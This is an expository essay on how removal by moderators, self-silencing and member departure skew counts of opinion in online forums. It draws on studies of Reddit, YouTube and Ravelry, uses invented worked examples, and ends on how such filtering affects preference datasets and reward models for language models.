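Even when people consent to a survey, its questions can change what they think or do. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have linked the 90-minute interviews of the American National Election Study to changes in participants' attitudes and behaviour, while the much shorter online interviews of the 2008 poll seemed to have little effect. Comparing a panel with a refreshment sample of newly recruited people doesn't separate this influence from attrition, because the new people have neither been interviewed before nor had the chance to drop out.

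Forum members who kept quiet because they feared the moderators may not answer the moderators' survey truthfully. An anonymous survey by outsiders would be safer, but the researchers could not match the answers to posts. They would have to ask each person whether they had posted about the proposal and whether the post was still up, and some would not know or would not want to say.

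## Whether removal depends on the opinion or only on the conduct

Collecting new data is expensive and may be unnecessary for views that moderators remove. Reweighting the remaining posts can make up for the removed ones if moderators respond only to conduct that an analyst can record, such as insults, but not if they respond to the opinion itself.

Both explanations fit what happened to the invented forum's 200 approving and 100 disapproving posts, of which 190 and 70 survived.

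| | Moderators respond to rudeness | Moderators respond to opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Approving posts, polite / rude | 180 / 20 | 160 / 40 |
| Disapproving posts, polite / rude | 40 / 60 | 80 / 20 |
| Survival rates | Polite 100%, rude 50% | Approving 95%, disapproving 70% |
| Surviving approving posts, polite / rude | 180 / 10 | 152 / 38 |
| Surviving disapproving posts, polite / rude | 40 / 30 | 56 / 14 |
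| Approval after reweighting by rudeness | 67% | 73% |

When moderators remove posts for rudeness, half the rude posts survive, so counting each surviving rude post twice restores the original 67%. When they remove posts for the opinion expressed, polite and rude posts survive at the same overall rate of 87%, so weighting by rudeness doesn't change the result.

### Two definitions of bias

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, set out two formal criteria for unbiased moderation. Independence requires moderators to remove equal shares of left-leaning and right-leaning content:

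P(removed | left) = P(removed | right)

Separation requires equal shares only among items that are alike in every respect that could justify removal, such as hate speech. If J stands for those respects, then for every value of J

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

Moderators who remove content only for rudeness violate independence if one side is ruder, but they satisfy separation. Jiang and colleagues prefer separation for that reason.

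Separation is nearly the same condition as missing at random, but J contains only legitimate reasons for removal, while an analyst can base weights on anything recorded. An analyst can therefore correct for some unfair filters. For example, if moderators unfairly remove half of all posts by newcomers, regardless of content, an analyst who knows the joining dates can still recover the balance of opinion.

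### Comments under political videos

The same researchers had already looked for bias on YouTube in *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019), using 84,068 comments on 258 videos from 91 channels. They compared copies of the comments from January and June 2018 and treated as moderated the 3% that had disappeared. They classified each video as left- or right-leaning according to whether Democrats or Republicans on Twitter were more likely to share its publisher's website.

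Comments disappeared more often from right-leaning videos, but those videos also attracted more dislikes, and the comments under them contained more swearing. The researchers therefore estimated each comment's probability of appearing under a right-leaning video given its recorded characteristics (its propensity score), and compared comments with similar scores. They repeated the procedure for three other features of the videos and comments.

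| Share of comments that disappeared | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning / right-leaning videos | 2.35% / 4.20% | 2.51% / 2.52% |
| Centrist / extreme channels | 2.14% / 3.65% | 2.36% / 3.57% |
| True / false videos | 1.92% / 3.42% | 1.17% / 3.32% |
| Comments posted before / after a fact-check of the video | 2.73% / 4.20% | 2.87% / 3.54% |

After matching, the difference between left and right was 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.16.

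This is good evidence that YouTube did not treat right-leaning videos much more harshly, but weak evidence about the opinions in the comments. Someone who attacks a conservative politician under that politician's own video counts as a commenter on a right-leaning video. Uploaders can remove comments, so those on both sides could have deleted criticism without producing any difference between left and right. The data also include comments that their authors deleted, and omit any that moderators removed before January.

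The controls may also remove differences in what people were arguing, not just in how they behaved. The researchers matched on eight categories of words that predicted removal. One was swearing, but another contained words such as "lie", "propaganda" and "bias", and others contained place names. When the researchers excluded videos close to the political centre, the result also shifted, sometimes towards bias against the left and sometimes towards bias against the right.

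The interval is probably too narrow as well, because comments under the same video share an uploader and a subject. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) show in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* that ignoring this kind of grouping can be misleading. They used 556,946 hourly view counts for 2,753 videos to test claims that TikTok secretly limits the reach of one side in political disputes. When they treated every count as independent, they found a gap with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. But the videos came from only 67 accounts, and with one value per account the gap disappeared. They could rule out moderate or large effects on reach, but not small ones. The YouTube study had 91 channels, so its estimate is also less precise than 84,068 comments would suggest.

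### Unpopular opinions on Ravelry

*Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (Shen, Yoder and colleagues, 2018) did find bias in Big Issues Debate, a political group on Ravelry, a site for people who knit and crochet. The study covered 350,376 posts by 3,320 users from 2007 to 2017. The group's moderators usually cross out offending text and leave it readable, so the researchers could see what the moderators had objected to.

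Members of the group can mark posts "agree" or "disagree". The researchers counted users as holding minority views if they attracted more disagreement than agreement in most of the threads they joined. Most of these users were conservatives. To measure conduct, the researchers used a statistical model to sort sentences into ten kinds of speech act, then selected the three most strongly associated with moderation: personal judgements, emotional outbursts, and challenges to other people's views.

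When posts had the same conduct score and moderators had corrected their writers equally often in the previous month, the odds of moderation were 5.7 times as high for users with minority views. Shen and colleagues nevertheless call the effect small, with a standardised size of 0.13, and its impact negligible.

An odds ratio of 5.7 is large for a conservative who wants equal treatment, but it matters much less to someone counting opinions when moderation is rare. If moderators delete 0.5% of majority-view posts, odds 5.7 times as high mean they delete 2.8% of minority-view posts. The retention ratio is then 0.995 / 0.972 = 1.02, and an even split looks like 50.6% to 49.4%. In the invented forum, the odds of removal are 8 times as high for disapproving posts. That bias isn't much stronger, but moderators remove so many posts that the retention ratio reaches 1.36.

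The figure may also overstate the Ravelry moderators' bias. Moderators judge posts that members flag, and conservatives had far more opponents to flag them, so moderators may have noticed more of the conservatives' violations. But the measure of conduct came from posts that moderators had already acted on. If moderators disliked a style of argument that conservatives favoured, the measure would count that style as bad conduct and hide some of the bias.

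### Moderators who disagree with a comment

The YouTube and Ravelry studies had no data on the moderators' own politics. *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation* (Huang, Choi and Wan, 2024) estimated the politics of both commenters and moderators in over a hundred Reddit communities, using removed comments from 1.2 million users. Moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that conflicted with their own political orientation. Huang told Godfrey (2024), in *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, that the bias was not limited to one side.

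This is the most direct evidence that removal on Reddit depends on opinion, but the paper's abstract doesn't give the size of the effect or mention any adjustment for rudeness. People who argue against a community's majority may well be angrier than those who agree with it. If so, some of the difference would come from conduct.

The Reddit and YouTube results can both be correct. Suppose one forum has left-wing moderators and another has right-wing moderators, and each forum receives 1,000 comments from each side. Both teams remove 2% of the comments they agree with and 6% of those they oppose. Across the two forums, moderators remove 80 left-wing and 80 right-wing comments. An analyst who pools the data therefore finds no bias and gets the overall balance of opinion right, but one who compares the forums overestimates how much their members differ. Such biases may not cancel exactly on Reddit.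 According to Dataconomy (2024), moderators in the study averaged 62 on a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), while users averaged 58.

Some moderators may not share the bias. The magazine Nautilus describes an experiment in which participants decided which political comments to remove. Participants who saw their political cause as part of their identity removed almost 30% of the comments they disagreed with and about 16% of those they agreed with. The others removed about 20% of both. The first group was therefore about 1.2 times as likely to keep a comment they agreed with as one they disagreed with, while the others were about equally likely to keep either. It isn't clear which group volunteer moderators resemble, though committed people may be more willing to do the work.

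Moderators can also differ in strictness without favouring anyone. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Democrats had a 0.69 probability of saying that a false headline should be removed, and Republicans had a 0.34 probability. The researchers distinguished people's wish to protect their own party from a general difference between the parties in willingness to remove content. If false headlines mostly help one side, replacing a Republican moderator with a Democratic one could change the balance of surviving posts even if both were impartial.

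### What controlling for conduct can show

All these comparisons depend on the measure of conduct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* cites a test of Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxic language, in which the single word "Arabs" scored 63% and "I love fuhrer" scored 3%. Which side behaves worse can also depend on the measure. Comments under right-leaning YouTube videos contained more swearing, but Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) found in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* that liberals on Twitter shared messages from members of Congress that a standard classifier rated as more toxic.

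A biased measure of rudeness affects judgements of fairness and estimates of opinion in different ways. Suppose a group of approving members and a group of disapproving members write 200 posts each, and each group's posts include 20 that contain insults and 40 that are blunt but not insulting. Moderators regard all the insulting posts as rude, but they regard blunt posts as rude only when they express disapproval. If they remove half of the posts they regard as rude, they remove 10 approving and 30 disapproving posts, and approving posts make up 53% of those that remain instead of 50%.

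| | Analyst shares the moderators' idea of rudeness | Analyst counts only insults as rude |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of "rude" posts, approving / disapproving | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Removal of other posts, approving / disapproving | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |
| Apparent bias | None | Against disapproval |
| Approval after reweighting | 50% | 53% |

An analyst who shares the moderators' prejudice wrongly concludes that they are fair but still estimates opinion correctly, because removal no longer depends on opinion once the analyst accounts for what the moderators considered rude. The fairer measure exposes the bias but barely improves the estimate. Judging moderators therefore requires a measure of conduct that is independent of their judgment, while reweighting their forum requires one that predicts their decisions, prejudices included. Choosing word categories because they predicted removal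 weakens the claim that YouTube's moderation was fair, but it would be a sensible way to build weights.

Word lists miss some conduct, such as sarcasm, attempts to derail a discussion and repeating the same argument many times. If disapproving members do more of these things, moderators who are responding to this conduct will seem to be punishing the members' opinion. Reweighting will fail too, because opinion still predicts removal among posts that look alike in the data.

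Some researchers have measured sites' trustworthiness more independently by asking people from the side that might complain of bias. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024) reports that Trump's supporters were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended as Biden's, but shared far more links to sites that even all-Republican panels considered untrustworthy. A neutral policy could therefore have produced unequal suspensions, though this doesn't prove that Twitter's policy was neutral.

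*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) relied on X's Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers. A note needs support from reviewers with different views. Reviewers flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. But Gamba and colleagues showed that the notes program can favour one side if its reviewers lean that way on average.

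Independent judges can also disagree with a platform. For *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), ten Arab annotators reviewed each of a set of Arabic posts that Facebook had removed during the conflict between Israel and Palestinians. All ten agreed that almost 30% of the posts broke no rule. One removed post was a prayer for the dead founder of Hamas, which a moderator might see as support for the organisation and a reader as ordinary mourning. The annotators' agreement suggests that Facebook removed many acceptable posts, but measuring bias between the two sides would require similar reviews of posts in Hebrew or from supporters of Israel.

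Sometimes opinion and conduct can't be separated even in principle, because a rule prohibits the opinion itself. In the survey experiment *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, respondents chose to remove 71% of posts that denied the Holocaust, 69% of those that denied an election result and 58% of those that denied climate change. A moderator who enforces a rule against election denial is responding to what people believe, so data on how politely they post can't correct a count of how many people hold that belief.

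### Violations that survive

Reddit's moderators removed only about one in twenty violations in 2016–17 and one in ten in 2020, which limits how far even a biased team can distort the data. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* reached these estimates with 97 classifiers, each trained on one large subreddit's past removals. The researchers selected surviving comments that at least 80 classifiers would have removed, and trained workers checked a sample of them. The paper estimates that 6.25% of surviving comments broke a site-wide norm in 2016–17 and 4.28% in December 2020. These figures come from the abstract and results; the introduction gives slightly higher ones.

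In 2016–17, moderators removed 35% of comments with links to pornography and 26% of those that abused or criticised moderators, but only 4% of inflammatory political claims and 4% of misogynistic or vulgar slurs. This may be partly because programs can easily recognise links.

Heated political opinions therefore mostly survived. If both sides wrote equal numbers of inflammatory claims, and moderators removed 8.6% of one side's and none of the other's, an even split would look like 52% to 48%. The 8.6% rate is an average over many subreddits, and a single strict team of moderators could distort the split much more. Complaints about moderators also express an opinion, but moderators removed them six times as often as inflammatory political claims.

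Because some violations of each type survive, an analyst can give them more weight to account for the ones removed. At the 2016–17 rates, each surviving complaint about moderators would count as 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 complaints. But the surviving violations may not be typical, since they were easier to read and more emotional than removed comments. That comparison included comments removed for breaking only local rules, so it doesn't show exactly how surviving and removed violations of the same norm differ. If moderators mainly remove abusive complaints and leave polite ones, weighting will correct the number of complaints but make the complainers seem more polite than they were.

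### Tests that would separate opinion from conduct

Larger collections of removals won't settle the dispute on their own. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, including the nature of the violations. But the reason given for a removal shows which rule the moderator applied, not whether the same moderator would have applied it to similar conduct from the other side.

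Researchers can test whether removal depends on the opinion or only on the conduct by varying the two separately. They could write each post in four versions, combining approval or disapproval with a polite or rude tone, and submit one version at random to each of many forums. King and colleagues used a similar method in China. If moderators remove 5% of approving posts and 30% of disapproving posts with the same tone, about 35 posts of each opinion should be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between 2% and 4% would take more than 1,100 of each, and so many fake posts would waste volunteers' time.

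Matching the versions is also difficult, because political insults rarely have exact opposites. People from both parties could first rate how offensive each version is. This might work, since *Illusory interparty disagreement* found that Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on which hate speech most needed removing. But participants' decisions still depended on the target. They removed 60% of posts that attacked Black people and 55% of those that attacked white people.

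Researchers could instead ask moderators to judge posts in a test queue that hides the posters' names and reverses the opinions at random. This needs no fake posts on a live forum, but it measures only how moderators judge posts, not which ones they notice. The people who check the moderators' decisions should not know what those decisions were. Guo and Caine (2025), in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*, found that the odds of removal were 1.7 times as high for posts and comments from temporary, anonymous accounts. They reviewed the 48 removed items from such accounts and judged that every one had broken a rule. The moderators may have been right each time, but the paper doesn't describe the review as blind, and knowing that the items had been removed could have influenced the reviewers.

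Automated moderators are easier to test, because researchers can submit thousands of matched posts without bothering anyone. Context still matters, because the same words can be abusive from one person and friendly from another. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits how language models moderate one example, reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use about themselves. The tests also must be repeated, as in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), because a company can change its model at any time.

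An analyst who only wants to correct a count of opinions can use a simpler test. For a few weeks, she could copy a forum's posts before moderators act on them, have people label the opinion and conduct in each one, and compare removal rates between opinions among posts with the same conduct. If the rates don't differ, she can reweight older posts by conduct, provided that the moderators and their habits haven't changed. If they do differ, she can calculate the retention ratio for moderation from the same sample.

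## How much is lost to silence and departure, compared with removal

A retention ratio for moderation corrects only for posts that somebody wrote. Researchers can sometimes recover removed posts by copying a forum in real time or obtaining its moderators' logs. Members who stayed silent left nothing to copy, and members who quit may have deleted their old posts. So the losses that are easiest to measure may not be the ones that distort an estimate most. In the invented forum, silence had a retention ratio of 2 and moderation a ratio of 1.36, but those numbers were chosen for convenience, and real forums may differ.

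### How much moderators remove

Reddit counted 2.2 billion new posts and comments from July to December 2025, according to the announcement of its transparency report. Over the same period, 154 million, or about 7%, disappeared because moderators or Reddit's staff removed them or users deleted their own. Moderators removed just over 81 million, or 3.7%, and the other 73 million combine staff removals with user deletions. Spam made up 54% of the staff's removals.

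Automatic programs made 68.6% of the moderators' removals. Human moderators therefore removed about 25 million items themselves, just over 1% of what users wrote. The programs follow rules that moderators chose, so their removals reflect what moderators want, but nobody judged the posts individually.

Alsup gives a much larger figure for the first half of 2025, claiming that moderators' removal notices replaced over 204 million posts. That is probably another combined total, since moderators accounted for only about half of the 154 million in the following six months. Copyright explains very little of the volume. Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit removed 258,855 items after copyright notices in the first half of 2026.

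Removal rates in some subreddits are much higher than the site-wide figures. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, calculated removal rates for 856,980 submissions to twelve political subreddits in 2022 and 2023. Moderators removed between 16.0% of submissions (on r/conspiracy) and 41.5% (on r/changemyview), with a median of 31.9%. These rates cover only the posts that open a discussion, while Reddit's totals include comments.

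The removal rate limits how far moderation can distort a count of opinions. The table shows the share that the favoured side would appear to have if both sides wrote equal numbers of posts.

| Share of posts that moderators remove | One side loses posts at twice the other's rate | One side loses all the removed posts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (all of Reddit) | 51% | 52% |
| 31.9% (median of the political subreddits) | 58% | 73% |

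Even completely one-sided moderation would hardly matter at the site-wide removal rate. Moderation could matter a great deal at the removal rate for political submissions, but only if moderators were extremely biased.

### What an abandoned draft shows

Facebook once measured a kind of silence directly. For *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, Sauvik Das and Adam Kramer counted a draft whenever someone typed at least five characters into a post or comment box, and classed it as censored if the person had not shared it within ten minutes. The software recorded the presence of text but not its content. Users held back 33% of posts and 13% of comments, according to Hyperallergic. HuffPost's *Self-Censorship on Facebook is Common, Study Finds* reports that 51% of users held back at least one post and 44% at least one comment.

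The study's best-known result is that 71% of users censored themselves, meaning they held back at least one draft in 17 days. This figure doesn't measure the share of opinions lost. Someone who starts ten comments, with a 13% chance of abandoning each, has about a 75% chance of abandoning at least one, but most of the comments will still appear.

Many of these drafts may not have been withheld opinions. A commenter in *Self-Censorship on Facebook (Paper)*, a thread on the Discourse software project's forum, points out that the ten-minute rule also counts people who got distracted, stopped to look something up, or spent a long time on a thoughtful post and then published it. Das and Kramer warned that their count probably included a substantial number of false positives, according to Outside the Beltway's *29% of Facebook Users Have No Filter Whatsoever*. But they also missed everyone who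 decided to keep quiet before typing anything.

Some of the drafts probably contained opinions. People with more politically diverse friends generally held back less, and Big Think mentions a smaller study in which Facebook users said they kept quiet to avoid starting an argument or causing offence. But to correct a count of opinions, an analyst needs to know whether one side holds back more than the other, and even Facebook couldn't find that out without the text of the drafts.

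### Asking people what they would post

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein asked people about specific opinions instead. They were testing the spiral of silence, a theory that people who believe they are outnumbered tend to keep quiet, which makes their view look even rarer and leads more of them to fall silent.

The researchers had a language model suggest controversial topics, such as abortion rights and military spending, and asked active members of two large subreddits which topics belonged there. Survey participants chose a side on each topic and estimated whether most of their subreddit agreed. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to post that view from their main account. The analysis used 439 answers from 58 people in twelve political subreddits.

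Participants said they were likely to post 27.9% of the views they thought were in the minority. For views they thought were in the majority, the paper gives both 47.2% and 52.8%. These add up to 100%, so one is presumably the share that participants were not likely to post. The retention ratio for posting is then 1.7 or 1.9, and the paper's own average across topics is about 2. If one side of an evenly divided forum believed it was outnumbered, these ratios would make the other side's share look like 63% or 65%.

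These are predictions about imaginary posts, and people may well post less than they expect to, though the ratio wouldn't change if both sides exaggerated equally. A more serious limitation is that Zhao and colleagues excluded views that participants thought their subreddit should not allow, which are probably the ones moderators remove most often. The participants also described themselves as active members, so the results may not apply to people who only read.

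Silence affects votes less than posts. Participants were likely to upvote 65.4% of the minority views they agreed with and 83.0% of the majority views, a ratio of 1.27. They would still upvote 53% of the minority views they would not post. However, a view can receive votes only if somebody posts it.

The same paper contains a rough check on real behaviour. On r/politics, 74.4% of shared links leaned liberal, while 58.6% of active members described themselves as liberal, which implies an overall retention ratio of about 2.1. If moderators removed 32% of links, and members' links originally matched their politics, removal alone could explain the gap only if moderators took down about 14% of liberal links and 58% of the others. Silence seems more likely to explain much of the gap. The comparison is loose, however, because members may share articles they disagree with, a few prolific posters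 can supply many of the links, and r/politics accepts links only from approved news organisations.

The larger survey by Wang and colleagues asked 390 people about six topics each. Respondents were willing to share an opinion in at least 1,627 of the 2,340 cases, or 70%. They were more likely to stay silent if they believed few of their connections agreed with them, if they had a larger audience, or if they rarely posted. After the researchers adjusted for these factors, Democrats and Republicans had nearly the same odds of staying silent.

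That result suggests that silence depends more on the audience than on the person's party. If so, conservatives may keep quiet in liberal forums and liberals in conservative ones. Pooling many forums would then cancel some of the distortion, as it can with biased moderators. An analyst who knows how often each member posts could correct for part of the silence by reweighting, but silence that comes from perceiving little support is harder to correct for because it depends on the opinion itself.

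### A case where the truth is known

Acceptance rates at large AI conferences are public, which gives a rare chance to compare what people report online with the truth. Researchers who submit papers to these conferences often discuss the results on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Zhu, Yin and Zhang (2025), in *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners*, read these discussions and recorded what authors wrote about nearly 1,900 of their own submissions.

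| | True acceptance rate | Rate claimed online | Implied retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conferences, on Reddit | 30.4% | 56.9% | 3.0 |
| Five conferences, on Zhihu | 30.4% | 62.6% | 3.8 |
| Four other conferences, both sites | 21.2% | 63.0% | 6.3 |

Authors whose papers were accepted were several times as likely to report the outcome as those whose papers were rejected, though the ratios are approximate because the rates are averages. Moderators have no obvious reason to delete news of a rejection, so nearly all of this difference probably comes from what authors chose to share.

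A ratio used to measure silence in one setting may not carry over to another that looks very similar. An analyst who applied the ratios from the first five conferences to the claims about the other four would estimate an acceptance rate of 31% to 36%, when the true rate was 21%.

Knowing the true acceptance rate doesn't remove the bias in review scores either. When Zhu and colleagues reweighted accepted and rejected papers to their true proportions, the average score was still too high. Accepted papers whose authors posted had fairly typical scores for accepted papers. But at ICLR, a conference that publishes all its scores, the rejected papers that people discussed had an average score higher than 80% to 99% of all rejected papers. The researchers call the authors who posted about these papers "complainers", because many were protesting the decision. In the Reddit threads about ICLR 2025,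 rejected papers had a slightly higher average score than accepted ones (6.53 against 6.45), so someone who relied on those threads might conclude that good reviews didn't help papers get accepted.

The scores that people posted without a decision clustered near the acceptance threshold, probably because authors with very high or very low scores had less reason to ask for advice. That threshold is above the middle of the range, so these posts also made typical scores look higher than they were.

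The ratios of 3 to 6 are poor estimates for a political forum because they concern acceptances and rejections rather than opinions. Embarrassment about a rejection may silence people more than an unpopular view does. But the ratios come from what people did rather than what they said they would do, and they show that silence alone can distort a count far more than the survey of Reddit users suggests.

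### Changed behaviour and departure after removals

After moderators remove a person's post, that person may adapt, fall silent or leave, and these responses are hard to tell apart. Alsup describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users' posts tended to break fewer rules and receive more upvotes. The effects were stronger when moderators explained the removal or offered guidelines, and users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

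Shan and Qiu think removals teach people what a community expects. The role of explanations supports this, but departures could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose moderators remove a post by each of 100 users. Sixty are careful and break a rule in 10% of their posts, while the other 40 do so in 50%, so the average is 26%. If 30 of the less careful users quit, the average among those who remain falls to 16%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. Comparing each user's later posts with their own earlier ones would reduce this problem, but people who quit have no later posts to compare.

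Opinions can also disappear when users really do learn from moderation. Learning to format posts correctly doesn't change the views a user expresses, but a user who learns that criticism of a proposal gets removed may stop criticising it. That user may then break fewer rules and collect more upvotes, but an analyst who reads only the later posts would miss their opinion.

Bans of whole communities raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2020 Reddit banned nearly 7,000 subreddits, and the company said that the number of users posting hateful content fell by 18%, according to The Verge's *Reddit reports 18 percent reduction in hateful content*. Some of those users may have left Reddit, while others may have stayed but stopped posting their opinions. A later survey of members would miss only those who left, but later posts would leave out the opinions of both groups. The 18% is also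 a net change, so it can't show how many people left.

### Silence that moderation causes

If people keep quiet because of the moderators, counting silence separately from removal understates the effect of moderation. Zhao and colleagues found that participants were less willing to post minority views in subreddits with higher removal rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the removal measure was associated with a drop of about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale for minority views, and almost no change for majority views. Zhao and colleagues had expected stricter moderation to reassure people with unpopular views by protecting them from abuse.

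This is weak evidence of cause and effect, because it compares only twelve subreddits, and the heavily moderated ones may differ in other ways. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people discussing their mental health were more willing to post, and to share vulnerable messages, where there were moderators. Moderation may therefore encourage some people to post and deter others. One interviewee in the survey by Wang and colleagues had noticed that people on YouTube "can't say certain words, or they get punished for it".

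Moderation can also silence people who aren't afraid of being moderated. Suppose both sides of the invented forum would post at a rate of 0.4 without moderation. Removals alone would make approval look like 58%. Members who disapprove might see this, conclude that they are outnumbered, and post half as often, which is roughly the ratio in Zhao and colleagues' survey. Approval would then look like 73%. Moderation would have caused all of this distortion, including the part that appears to come from silence.

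The next table shows what happens to the disapproving posts as moderators become stricter. In the first column, moderators remove nothing and all 200 approving posts survive. In each of the other two, 190 approving posts survive.

| | No removals | Moderators remove 30% of disapproving posts | Moderators remove 60% of disapproving posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproving posts that members write | 200 | 100 | 25 |
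| Disapproving posts that moderators remove | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Disapproving posts that survive | 200 | 70 | 10 |
| Apparent approval | 50% | 73% | 95% |

In the middle column, the forum loses 130 disapproving posts to moderation, but only 30 of them appear in the moderators' records. When the moderators become stricter, the number of removals halves even though the filter is much stronger. An analyst who judged the filter by its removals would think it had weakened.

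Copying posts before moderators act doesn't show how much moderation deters people from writing. To measure that, researchers would have to compare how much people write under different levels of moderation, ideally after randomly assigning new members to those levels. Even then, they would need to know who had stopped writing and who had left.

### Which loss dominates for which population

How much each loss matters depends on whose values the analyst wants to learn. Suppose again that 300 of the invented forum's 500 disapproving members leave, this time before a new discussion of the proposal, and everyone else behaves as before. Members then write 200 approving and 40 disapproving posts, of which 190 and 28 survive, so approval appears to be 87%.

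| Target population | True approval | Ratio for departure | Ratio for silence | Ratio for moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original 1,000 members | 50% | 2.5 | 2 | 1.36 |
| The 700 current members | 71% | does not apply | 2 | 1.36 |
| The 240 current members who wrote posts | 83% | does not apply | does not apply | 1.36 |

If the goal is to learn the values of people who posted, the losses that matter most come from moderators removing posts and users deleting their own. Users often deleted their own posts on the advice forums that Reagle studied.

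Among current members, silence usually accounts for most of the missing views, and so for most of the width of any range based on weak assumptions. The survey evidence also suggests that silence can shift the balance of visible opinion more than moderation does at ordinary removal rates. A political forum that removes a third of its submissions could be an exception if its moderators strongly favour one side.

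If the target is everyone who ever belonged to the forum, departure may matter as much as silence or more. The table's ratio of 2.5 is an assumption. The studies of removals and bans don't provide a measured ratio because they don't establish which opinions left. The loss also depends on when the discussion took place. An old discussion may still represent people who have since left, if they posted in it and the forum kept their posts, but it may then be a poor guide to the current members' views. Later discussions don't include the departed members' views.

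## What filtered data do to AI systems that learn from them

An analyst who knows the retention ratio can correct a count of opinions, but a developer who trains a language model on the same posts has no single figure to correct, because the posts may affect any answer the model gives. The posts are only part of the model's training. Models learn first from huge collections of text (pretraining), then from example conversations, and often from people's choices between answers. Views can go missing at every stage, and later stages may also hide the effects of earlier filtering.

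### Turning forum votes into preference pairs

Forum votes are an easy way to collect people's choices between answers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, created by Ethayarajh, Zhang, Wang and Jurafsky, contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the one with the higher score counts as the preferred answer. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, has more than a million examples from Reddit and Stack Exchange.

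A post needs a score of at least 10 to qualify, and each comment needs at least 2. Every comment starts at 1, so this excludes comments that nobody upvoted as well as those that readers voted down. The creators also left out edited posts, adult content, and anything by moderators or deleted accounts. Comments that moderators had already removed are missing too, because they have no text left to compare.

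Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them, so the creators kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. One line of the published rules gives the reverse order, but the introduction and the recorded time differences match the order given here.

| Comment | Hours after the post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 40 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 12 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
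| E | 5 | −6 |

Seven of the ten possible pairs are excluded because they include D or E, whose scores are too low. Two more are excluded because they pair A with a later comment that has a lower score. In the only pair left, readers preferred C to B. The dataset would contain nothing about A, the comment they liked most, or D and E, the two they liked least.

The timing rule makes each label more trustworthy but leaves a biased sample of pairs. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain a quick answer and a careful one, the quick answer came first in 800 of them, and readers prefer the careful answer 60% of the time regardless of order. The rule keeps only pairs in which the later answer won, which leaves 480 wins for careful answers and 80 for quick ones. Careful answers therefore appear to win 86% of the time, because the rule keeps their wins at four times the rate of quick answers' wins. Even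 if readers preferred quick answers 60% of the time, careful ones would appear to win 73% of the remaining pairs. A developer could use the recorded times to reweight the pairs, but only by assuming that order doesn't affect votes, and the rule was introduced because order does affect them.

Earlier votes also influence later ones, because readers can see a comment's current score and a high score attracts more upvotes. Stanford warns in its description of the dataset that people voting without seeing the scores might have chosen differently.

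### Answers that appear in no pair

Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. They usually take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that produces a single score, r, and adjust the model to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

Here σ converts a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The pairs then provide information about a feature's weight only if the two answers in some pairs differ in that feature.

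Suppose an answer's score is its level of detail plus w times the number of insults it contains. If no surviving pair contains an insult, w is multiplied by zero in every comparison, so all values of w fit the votes equally well. A polite answer with a detail level of 1 scores 1, while an answer with a detail level of 3 and one insult scores 3 + w. The insulting answer scores higher only if w is above −2, which cannot be determined from the votes.

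A real reward model will still give the insulting answer a score, based on what it learned in pretraining and on how closely the answer resembles answers it was trained on. The score may well be sensible, since plenty of ordinary text shows that people dislike insults. But it is an extrapolation, because the forum's members never voted on anything like that answer.

Test results can hide this problem. A model trained on all 18 subreddits picks the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of test pairs, but those pairs passed through the same filter as the training pairs. The dataset's creators warn that accuracy will be poor on unrelated subreddits, and that the data lack the toxic content a model would need in order to learn to avoid harm.

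Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how badly extrapolation can fail. They used a dataset in which some people judged chatbot answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and the two groups had written different kinds of prompts. They trained three reward models on data that paired each goal with only one kind of prompt. On the combinations missing from their training data, the models chose the right answer slightly less than 55% of the time, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved as the researchers added those combinations. The labels for them were synthetic, so the size of the failure might differ with real judgements.

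### Search systems that choose among surviving comments

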